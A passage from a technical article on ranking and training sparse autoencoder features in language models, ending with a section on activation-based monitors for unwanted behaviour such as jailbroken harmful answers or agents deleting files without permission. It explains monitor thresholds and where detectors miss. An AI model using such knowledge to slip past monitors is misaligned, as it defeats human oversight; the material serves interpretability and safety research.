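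Some evidence links clarity to importance across a single neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the model relied more on a neuron's stronger activations, which were also easier to describe precisely. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. This supports describing neurons by their strong activations, but it doesn't show that the neurons with the clearest descriptions matter most.

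Researchers can also test whether a description improves people's understanding, by asking them to predict, with and without the description, what the model will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two such experiments on heat maps for image models. The maps didn't improve people's predictions in one experiment and helped only slightly in the other.

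## When and why the rankings disagree

Rankings by reconstruction contribution and by effect on the output are sure to match only if the model is equally sensitive to changes along every feature's direction.

### The condition for agreement

Removing a feature with strength z and decoder direction d moves the activation by −zd. This raises the squared error by about z²‖d‖², because the dot-product term in the leave-one-out formula averages out to about zero. The effect on KL divergence depends on how the logits change. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Then g = Jd gives the change in each token's logit per unit of the feature, and removing the feature changes the logits by about −zg.

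KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero. For small edits, it therefore grows with the square of the edit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,z^2\,d^{\top}F\,d, \qquad F = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)J$$

Here p is the vector of next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that F is the exact curvature of the KL divergence at the starting point, even though it needs only first derivatives of the network. Multiplying out the matrices gives a simpler expression:

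$$d^{\top}F\,d = \sum_t p_t\,(g_t - \bar g)^2, \qquad \bar g = \sum_t p_t\,g_t$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A feature that raises every logit equally scores zero, and one that changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens scores close to zero.

The sensitivity along a feature is s = dᵀFd/‖d‖², so the KL divergence is ½s times the reconstruction error. If s is the same for every feature on every token, the two measures differ only by a constant factor and give the same ranking. If s differs between two features, the measures will rank them in opposite orders at some strengths. For example, if s is 4 for feature A and 1 for feature B, and both directions have length one, then B ranks higher by reconstruction error and A ranks higher by KL divergence whenever B's strength is between one and two times A's. The rankings can still match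 by luck, for example if the strongest features also have the highest sensitivity.

Sensitivity also changes from token to token. Suppose removing a feature lowers one token's logit by 1, and only one other token is possible. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.125, and the true value is 0.120. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.99 instead, the formula predicts 0.005, and the true value is 0.007. The same edit has about one-seventeenth of the effect when the model is confident.

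Squared error also depends on the units of the activation, which are arbitrary. If someone multiplies one coordinate by 10 and changes the later layers to divide it by 10, the outputs stay the same, but a feature along that coordinate contributes 100 times as much to reconstruction. Its effect on KL divergence doesn't change because the sensitivity along that coordinate falls by a factor of 100. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this argument for every invertible linear change of coordinates.

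### How unequal sensitivity is in real models

Picozzi also tested the formula on SAE features in Pythia-410M. In 303 ablations of 57 features, he set one active feature to zero at a time and compared the predicted KL divergence with the measured one. The rank correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the feature's strength alone. Strength did fairly well partly because every ablated feature was active at the time, so differences in firing frequency could not affect the ranking. The formula should be less accurate for larger edits, such as those in many steering experiments.

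Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how much sensitivity varies in the final layer of GPT-2, where two directions carry 90% of the variance. He moved activations by 5% of their typical length along different directions and measured the effect on the output:

| Directions | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight with the highest sensitivity | 6.0 |
| Eight random | 0.56 |
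| Eight with the highest variance | 0.12 |

The top row is high partly because Quemy chose those directions for their effect. More surprisingly, the directions that matter most for reconstruction had about a fifth of the effect of random ones. In the final layers of Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, variance was spread over many more directions, and the high-variance directions roughly coincided with those that most affected the logits.

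Salfati's *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) seems to conflict with this. When he added a little noise along each of GPT-2's 768 principal directions, sensitivity averaged over tokens was roughly uniform. He defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance by that definition would be exactly as concentrated as variance. Another of his results fits unequal sensitivity better. Keeping only the eight directions with about 95% of the variance in GPT-2's middle blocks raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Averaging over tokens may have hidden differences in sensitivity in the noise test, especially if rises and falls in probability canceled out.

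Averaging also caused a problem in Quemy's work on GPT-2's middle layers. He averaged F over many tokens and kept the directions that scored highest, but this preserved the model's predictions no better than keeping the directions with the most variance, because the later layers respond differently on each token. Researchers who rank features by the formula should therefore compute z²dᵀFd on each token and average the results, rather than multiply average squared strength by average sensitivity.

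Standard SAE training ignores these differences, even though small changes in some directions have no effect on the output (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026). Measuring how far the logits move doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the directions in the final layer that move the logits least. These directions account for a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidate tokens, so a ranking by logit distance undervalues them.

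### Three features, four rankings

An invented example shows how far the rankings can diverge even when features don't interact. Suppose a dictionary has three features with orthogonal decoder directions of length one. P tracks position in a text, T tracks the topic, and D is active when an AI agent is about to delete a file. Each moves one logit of interest, and the clarity scores are assumed.

| | P | T | D | Order |
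|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | |
| Strength when active | 10 | 3 | 2 | |
| Logit change per unit | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | |
| **Mean squared strength** | 50 | 1.8 | 0.004 | P, T, D |
| **Average logit change** | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.004 | T, P, D |
| **Logit change when firing** | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4 | D, T, P |
| **Clarity score** | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.8 | T, D, P |

Someone who could inspect only one feature would choose P when ranking by reconstruction, T when ranking by average effect or clarity, and D when ranking by effect when firing. Each choice is correct for the property being ranked.

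D ranks last by average logit change only because it is rare. If the test prompts made it fire on more than 7.5% of tokens while the other two features stayed the same, it would rank first. It would still not rank first by reconstruction score even if it fired on every token, because its mean squared strength would be 4, compared with P's 50.

The ranking also depends on the output metric. Suppose each logit belongs to one of two tokens that are equally likely before the feature is removed. The average KL divergence is then 0.0006 for P, 0.052 for T and 0.0013 for D. D overtakes P because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small logit change, which gives more weight to rare large effects than to frequent small ones.

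None of these formulas includes clarity, so it may not agree with any of them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, had already treated finding concepts in image classifiers as a reconstruction problem and scoring their importance as a separate attribution problem. Principal component analysis reconstructed activations best, with a relative error of 0.54 in one network. Non-negative matrix factorization, which can only add parts together, had an error of 0.57 but gave concepts that people found easier to interpret.

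Fel and colleagues also point out that a variance score misses constant features. If every picture in the set shows a dog's head, the score misses the "dog head" concept, even though the classifier may depend on it.

### Features that can be steered but not read

Ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found examples in a toy model with 32 known true features and only eight dimensions to store them in. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. A match counted as recovery if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

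He then activated each true feature on its own and checked whether its match fired. If the match never fired, he called it inert, since ablating a feature that is already off has no effect. In a good SAE, with four active features per token, 2 of the 22 matches were inert, compared with 17 in a deliberately poor one with 13 active features.

The abstract misleadingly gives the higher figure as "up to 77%" of recovered features. Only one of the 17 inert matches in the poor SAE reached the 0.90 threshold, so the other 16 had not been recovered. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure, 3 of the 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and 2 of the 22 in the good one were inert.

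All five inert matches in the retrained SAEs had cosine similarities above 0.98 and shared the same cause. The toy model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair. Because an SAE's strengths can't be negative, this feature fired for only one member of the pair.

Steering still worked for the other member. When Bal gave these SAE features a negative strength, the output for the missing true feature rose by 143 to 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs across the five pairs, although ablation had no effect. Someone could therefore use the SAE feature to control the missing concept precisely, even though monitoring that feature would never reveal the concept.

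How serious this is depends on the matching rule. If Bal had required the directions to have the same sign, he would have rejected all five matches, and none of the recovered features in either retrained SAE would have been inert. The warning is useful because people often ignore the sign when they compare directions, but the results don't show that closely aligned features are usually inert. They also come from one toy model and one training run per SAE.

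Bal tried the same test on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts that he defined with short sets of prompts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of the seven was inert, which is too small a sample to estimate how often matching features are inert. One SAE feature was the closest to eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A feature's similarity to a concept's direction can therefore be a poor guide to what the feature represents, at least when the direction comes from a handful of prompts.

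### Selective features with modest effects

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) compared several measures on one task in GPT-2. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts, then looked for features that fired much more when a given name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

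Fifteen of these features together explained 30.7% of the variance, while the ten strongest features on each prompt explained 84% and the whole SAE explained 99.7%. Ranking features by reconstruction would therefore have put many others above those that look most relevant to the task.

Removing one name feature lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by about 0.7 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. When Munigety removed all fifteen name features, the average difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts.

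This experiment is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant ways to find the answer, though the conclusion may be right. Each feature fires mainly for one name, so removing all fifteen takes away only about one active name feature per prompt. Since the right name starts with an average lead of 3.71, losing one feature worth about 0.7 would rarely change the answer even if the model had no backup. A better test would remove several features that support the *same* name on the same prompt.

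Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when ablated (correlation −0.56), though a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance with so few features. The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity of 322 and an effect of 0.34, while the one for "Jane" had a selectivity of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Selectivity was a ratio of two average strengths, so it could be very large just because the feature was barely active when its name was the wrong answer.

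Munigety reworded the prompts to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid", but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary". A ranking by ablation on one wording may therefore not hold for another, even if the features still fire in the right places.

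This result comes from a single task in a small model, with a small SAE trained only on that task. It also depended on the choice of names. On eight names that were not in the training prompts, the strongest name features were three that fell outside the ten most selective and were missing from a ranking based on the original names.

### Features a probe reads and features that drive the answer

The truth-probe and gradient rankings that Tiwari and colleagues compared had little in common, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Besides the sets described earlier, they removed 16 features chosen in other ways and measured how often the model, which was instructed to answer falsely, switched between "True" and "False":

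| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features chosen for their alignment with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed the model's answer only half as often. The KL divergence was also lower (0.05, compared with 0.11 for the shared features), even though the edits were larger, taking away 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7%. Removing the shared features therefore produced roughly 13 times as much KL divergence per unit of squared length.

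In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the set of features that changed the most answers when removed was chosen using the probe, without information about the model's output, even though the study's title suggests that the problem lies with probes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, which favors features that are both aligned with the probe and strongly active. Only 3 of the filter's 16 features were among the 16 most closely aligned with the probe. Removing the filter's 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction from the activation, which changed 18.1% of answers.

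The gradient-only ranking did badly for a similar reason. Unlike attribution, it ignores how strongly a feature fires. The results are therefore a stronger argument against ignoring firing strength than against using probes. However, the researchers fitted the filter to all the prompts, so it needs testing on new ones.

Changing the model's answers also didn't necessarily make them honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features influence which word the model chooses, but the experiment doesn't show that they control whether it deceives. The test covered only one model, one layer and one SAE.

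### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When two rankings disagree, a few checks can show why. If the sensitivity along a feature is fairly constant across the tokens where it fires, its average KL cost is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{firing frequency} \times \text{mean squared strength when firing} \times d^{\top}F\,d$$

The rankings can disagree because reconstruction contribution leaves out sensitivity and the effect when firing leaves out frequency. The simplest check is to recompute both rankings using only tokens where each feature fires. If they then agree, frequency caused the disagreement. In the example with P, T and D, this changes the order by logit effect from T, P, D to D, T, P, while the order by squared strength stays the same, at 100, 9 and 4.

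The remaining disagreement in that example comes from sensitivity. To test for this in a real model, researchers can calculate dᵀFd for the features near the top of each ranking. They can also ablate those features on the same tokens and divide each KL divergence by the squared length of the edit.

The formula assumes that the rest of the model responds smoothly to a small change, so it can miss redundancy. If a backup feature restored nine tenths of T's effect whenever T was ablated, T's average logit change would fall from 0.3 to 0.03. T would then rank below P unless researchers ablated both T and its backup together.

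Redundancy can also move features up a ranking. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the loss, then looked for the same features in SAEs trained from other random starts. In the five models with the clearest effect, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Many of these top features were the tilted ones described earlier, which together reconstruct the direction of the massive activations. Removing one breaks the cancellation between them and damages the model. At most 4% of the features in use were partly aligned with the dominant direction, and excluding them raised the share of the top 50 with a match to 77.5–96%. In GPT-2, the exclusion also cut the average effect of removing a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from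 broken cancellation.

How often redundancy matters probably depends on the type of SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted redundant pairs of features in over 600 SAEs. Among the top 100 features, 71% belonged to at least one such pair in standard ReLU SAEs, compared with 21% in TopK SAEs and 4% in Matryoshka SAEs.

The last common cause is that a feature can read one concept with its encoder and write another with its decoder, because training doesn't force the two to match. Researchers can check the encoder by measuring how often the feature fires with and without the concept, and check the decoder by steering with the feature on prompts where the concept is absent. Bal recommends checking the firing first, because it takes only one pass through the encoder and would have exposed all five of his inert matches.

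## Training dictionaries to match the model's outputs

Accounting for sensitivity can correct how a dictionary's features are ranked, but it can't add features that the dictionary never learned. An ordinary SAE is trained to minimize squared error, so it may use many features to represent directions along which activations vary a lot but that hardly affect the model's output. Researchers can avoid this by training the SAE to preserve the model's output instead.

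### From squared error to KL divergence

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call this end-to-end training. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the language model on a text twice, as for patched-in loss, and record its next-token probabilities: p in the original run and p̂ in the patched one.
2. Compute the KL divergence between p and p̂, and add the usual penalty on total strength.
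3. Trace the gradient of this loss back through the later layers and use it to adjust the SAE. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The output-matching loss does not compare the reconstruction with the original activation, so the two can be far apart as long as the later layers turn them into similar probabilities.

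Braun and colleagues also tested a version that adds squared error at the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|a_k - \hat a_k\|^2$$

Here l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, and a_k and â_k are the activations at layer k in the original and patched runs. The weight β controls how much these "downstream" errors count. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the loss still doesn't directly penalize poor reconstruction at the SAE's own layer.

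### Results on GPT-2

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2's residual stream, using dictionaries of 46,080 features and about 400 million tokens. At layer 6, they picked one SAE of each kind so that the rise in patched-in loss was similar:

| Training | Active features per token | Live features | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
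| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A live feature is one that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The downstream SAE had more active features than the pure end-to-end one but raised the loss less. Across the full range of settings, the two kinds needed about the same number of active features for a given loss. With 50 to 300 active features per token, both raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did.

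Training SAEs to match the model's outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE took under 5 hours on a single GPU, and each of the others took over 11. The extra compute doesn't explain the better results, because ordinary SAEs barely improved with twice the training data or a dictionary two-thirds larger.

Braun and colleagues ran an automated test of feature clarity, using simulation to score descriptions of about 200 features per SAE. Ordinary and downstream SAEs with similar numbers of active features had similar scores. Among SAEs with similar loss, the downstream ones scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The test used only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so it shows little about weaker activations.

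The ordinary SAE had separate features for phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE had features for "by" in a broad range of contexts. In one group of features that mostly tracked late positions in a text, 91 came from the ordinary SAE and 18 from the downstream one. Braun and colleagues caution that the downstream SAE may have positional features outside this group.

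### A high-variance direction with little effect

Output training leaves out some features that an ordinary SAE learns, most clearly at layer 10. Braun and colleagues plotted the features of an ordinary SAE and a downstream SAE from that layer on a map that places similar directions close together. One region contained 593 ordinary features, about 2% of that SAE's live features, and only 2 downstream ones. The features in this region had no obvious theme, but they pointed partly away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

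That direction almost exactly matches that of GPT-2's massive activation on the first token of a text. The ordinary SAE reconstructed it faithfully. In the downstream SAE, the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.996 on the first token but only 0.262 on later tokens.

To find out whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues scrambled the direction at every position except the first. If v is the direction, with length one, and x′ is an activation from another text, the edit is

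$$x \leftarrow x - (v\cdot x)\,v + (v\cdot x')\,v$$

This leaves everything else in the activation unchanged. The output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. The ordinary SAE had therefore used hundreds of features around a direction whose exact value hardly affected the output on most tokens.

The edit doesn't show that the model could work without the direction. Resampling kept the value within its usual range, which later layers may still depend on. The exact value could also matter a great deal for a few tokens without changing the average much.

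### The same output by another route

Pure end-to-end training optimizes only the output, so the patched model may reach the right answer differently from the original model. Suppose GPT-2 combines "Italy" and "capital city" in its later layers to produce "Rome". An SAE placed before those layers could learn a feature that directly makes "Rome" more likely and skips that step. The KL divergence would be low and ablating the feature would have a large effect, but the feature would misrepresent how the original model finds the answer.

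Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem. With the pure end-to-end SAE patched in, activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. Part of the difference was in scale. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions averaged only 31% of the length of the original activations, excluding the first token. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each component uses them, which limits the harm from shrinking them. But shrinking still changes the computation, because whatever later layers add is about three times as large relative to the shrunken activation. Correcting for scale greatly improved the match, although the end-to-end SAE remained the worst of the three.

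This shrinkage also makes reconstruction contribution a poor way to rank such a dictionary's features. The leave-one-out score simplifies to average squared strength only if training has minimized squared error, and pure end-to-end training never does this.

A related objection is that the features depend on the random seed. When Braun and colleagues trained two pure end-to-end SAEs from different seeds, the decoder directions were quite different, even though the SAEs did about equally well on loss and sparsity. Ordinary and downstream SAEs learned similar features across seeds.

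A likely reason is that the model's output doesn't determine the features' directions. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, features pointing along (1, 0) and (1, 5) produce the same output at equal strength, so KL divergence can't distinguish them. Squared error can, because the second feature adds a component that isn't in the activation. A researcher who ranks the features of a pure end-to-end SAE may therefore have to redo the ranking after retraining it. Bal recommends repeating causal tests after any retraining, since a feature's causal link to a concept is specific to one trained SAE.

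### What the downstream term gains and loses

Adding squared error at later layers addresses both objections. A feature that skips a step will usually make the activations in between differ from the original model's, which raises the loss. The added term also penalizes arbitrary components such as the 5 in (1, 5), because the residual stream carries them forward to later layers. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the downstream SAE's errors at later layers were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's.

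But squared error at a later layer has the same weakness as squared error at the SAE's own layer, since both count differences that don't affect the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may lead the SAE to learn less important features. For example, at layer 6, the pure end-to-end SAE shrank the massive activation on the first token to 11% of its original length, while the downstream SAE kept it at 99%.

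The weight β therefore matters a lot, and no value is obviously right. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10. The smaller weight may partly explain why the layer-10 SAE could ignore the high-variance direction on most tokens. With a larger weight, it might have needed many of the same features as the ordinary SAE.

### Optimizing the yardstick

Researchers already used patched-in loss to judge SAEs, so training on a similar objective could be criticized for raising the score without improving the SAEs. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and that optimizing for this directly therefore makes sense.

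That is a good defense of the training target, but it means a low patched-in loss is no longer independent evidence of good features. Other tests have given less favorable results. Lee and Heimersheim took features that were inactive in a text and added their directions to GPT-2's activations at layer 6. For SAEs with about 30 active features per token, pure end-to-end features changed the output least. Ordinary features had more effect than downstream ones when the additions were small, though the gap narrowed as the additions grew.

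Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features spread too evenly over all possible directions, including those that real activations rarely use. Shrinkage may also contribute. In a reconstruction a third of the normal length, a feature can be weaker and still have the same effect, so its direction may look weak when added to a full-length activation. In either case, end-to-end training makes the active features reproduce the output together, which doesn't guarantee that each one has a large effect by itself.

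Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, ran SAEBench on SAEs trained from start to finish with KL divergence plus squared error at their own layer. These SAEs did notably worse on several metrics than SAEs trained mainly on squared error, despite similar patched-in loss. Chanin found two of these metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, unreliable, but the scores for feature absorption and for changing one fact without changing others were also lower. Karvonen notes that the features might be truer to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests. This is possible, but the different-route problem is a reason not to assume it.

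Research on other learned interventions shows that the training objective can greatly affect measured importance. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one input to another. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. This can happen because the rest of the activation pushes the answer the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to produce a target effect rather than to produce larger effects.

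End-to-end training also optimizes a dictionary to match the model's original output, so it doesn't reward features just for having large effects. But it constrains only their combined effect. Two features that change a logit by +3 and −2 give the same output as one feature that changes it by +1, and both would rank above that feature by the size of their ablation effects.

### Using gradients to choose active features

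Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept squared error as the loss but changed which features may be active. They had found that the effect of an equally large change to an activation could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction. Instead of the features with the largest strengths, as in TopK, their gradient-aware SAE keeps those with the largest values of

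$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|g\cdot d_i|\big)$$

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. They set β, a different constant from the one in the downstream loss, to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. If feature A has strength 6 and a gradient of 0.00001 along its direction, it scores 12. Feature B, with strength 4 and a gradient of 0.00004, scores 20 and is chosen first, although a TopK SAE would prefer A.

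On GPT-2, these SAEs raised the loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. The difference in steering was much larger. Olmo and colleagues pushed the activation along each feature's decoder direction and measured the probability added to the tokens the direction points to. The average increase was more than five times that of TopK features, and other tokens changed less. The strongest features of each kind had similar effects, so the higher average came mainly from having fewer features that did almost nothing.

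Three people also judged 384 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They found gradient-aware and TopK features about equally clear, and end-to-end features slightly less clear.

Like attribution, the method's selection can miss features whose effect shows up only with a larger change. It also uses the gradient of the loss, which depends on the actual next token, so while a model is writing, the features active on the latest token can't be computed until the next one is known. This matters less for finding steering directions. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) reports a similar division for directions built to represent chosen concepts, with gradients better suited to interventions and activation values to detection.

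### Fine-tuning an ordinary SAE

Output training may not need to last long. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for most of a 500-million-token run and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The weight α is recalculated on every batch. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.5, α is 200, and each part contributes 50. The total stays at 100, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the original loss still has the right relative size.

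This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the original and patched models. On Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and was still improving when training ended.

Much of the gain seems to come from correcting a simple error. A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain. Small corrections applied after the SAE achieved about 60% of it, but added almost nothing once the SAE had been fine-tuned. If ordinary SAEs had missed most of the features that affect the output, such limited changes would probably not have helped so much.

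Keeping squared error in the training loss also had no real downside. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same patched-in loss but much worse reconstruction.

On SAEBench, fine-tuning made standard ReLU SAEs better at detecting concepts and at changing one fact without changing others, but worse at removing spurious correlations. Its effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. Fine-tuning is therefore most useful when the error term is the main obstacle, as it often is in tracing which features led to an output.

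### Larger models in 2026

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* extends the comparison to eight models, the largest of which were Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Its own method trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next, working backwards from the last layer. Only the last layer trains directly on the output. These are averages over the eight models:

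| Method | KL divergence after patching | Further rise after ablating the most active features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| TopK SAE | 0.083 | 0.107 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.048 | 0.216 |

The advantage of end-to-end training over ordinary SAEs extended beyond GPT-2. Ablating the most active features in end-to-end dictionaries also had about twice as much effect as ablating those in ordinary SAEs, so how strongly a feature activates is a better guide to its importance in end-to-end dictionaries.

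End-to-end features were also better for steering. On Gemma-2-2B, they shifted the measured probability of positive sentiment by 0.193, compared with 0.161 for ordinary features. This is consistent with Lee and Heimersheim's results because the tests differed. They added single random features at equal lengths, whereas the sentiment test combined features chosen for the task and adjusted the strength so that every method changed the output distribution by the same amount.

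End-to-end training is slow, especially on larger models. It took four times as long as ordinary training on GPT-2 Large and six times as long on Gemma-2-2B (50 hours instead of 8.2). The sparse-to-sparse method took only about 1.5 times as long because it doesn't need gradients from the language model. Its only run on Mistral-7B had no comparison, so it is unclear whether the advantages hold at that size.

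*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) changes what the SAE has to reproduce. The features for one step of a model's reasoning must contain enough information to regenerate the words of that step. The loss is cross-entropy on the written text, so it rewards predicting those words rather than matching the model's original probabilities.

### Rare behaviors missing from the training text

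Training on the model's outputs should help with a rare behavior if the training text includes examples of it. In the invented example with the features P, T and D, the deletion feature D accounted for less than 0.01% of the three features' total mean squared strength, but 2.4% of their total average KL divergence. Training an SAE on KL divergence would therefore favor learning D much more strongly than training it on reconstruction error.

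If the behavior never appears in the training text, this advantage disappears and output training may do harm. Suppose a model represents whether each user is an administrator, but uses this information only when someone asks it to delete an account. If the training text contains no such requests, dropping the information does not increase KL divergence. It would still increase squared error somewhat, because the information varies from one conversation to another. An ordinary dictionary might therefore contain a feature for administrators, while an end-to-end dictionary has none to rank. Including squared error at later layers in the training loss would reduce this risk if those layers also carry the information.

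Braun and colleagues define a feature's importance by the model's behavior on the training distribution, so their method guarantees nothing about behavior outside it. The evidence from larger models doesn't resolve this, because *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* did not test robustness to different kinds of text.

If examples of the behavior are available, adding them to the training text is still the more direct remedy. A dictionary can even be trained on a single domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), for example, describes training ordinary squared-error SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on only medical questions and answers. Researchers could also save the examples for a short period of output-based fine-tuning.

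To test which objective works better for behaviors missing from the training text, researchers could choose a behavior they already know how to trigger and remove every instance of it from that text. They could then train an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end SAE on the rest, and check which one has features that fire when the behavior occurs and whose ablation changes the behavior.

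## Choosing features to detect unwanted behavior

A monitor reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when a property appears, such as a harmful request or a plan to delete files without permission. A feature can serve this purpose without causing the behavior, as long as it fires when the property is present and not otherwise, including on text unlike the examples researchers used to choose it.

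Such monitors matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward methods that inspect activations directly.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor's alarm threshold determines its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor catches 90 harmful conversations but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it flags about 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to check.

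Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it can hide large differences at the strict thresholds required for monitoring. Suppose monitor A scores half of the harmful conversations above every harmless one and the other half no better than chance. Monitor B scores every harmful conversation above 75% of the harmless ones but below the other 25%. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, A catches half of the harmful conversations and B catches none.

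### Good detectors with no effect on the output

Suppose users have found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Two invented features fire on these requests:

| Feature | Fires on harmful requests | Fires on harmless requests | Harmful answers that ablation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful request" | 95% | 0.1% | 0% |
| "Step-by-step instructions" | 90% | 30% | 60% |

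Under the jailbreak, the model no longer refuses requests it recognizes as harmful, so ablating the "harmful request" feature changes nothing. Ranking features by ablation effect would put the "instructions" feature first, and a monitor that used that feature would flag 30% of harmless requests.

Ablation can also miss a good detector, because removing a feature that has a backup may not change the model's behavior. A feature that records what an agent has just done can't have caused that action, but it can still be used to detect it.

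### Feature absorption

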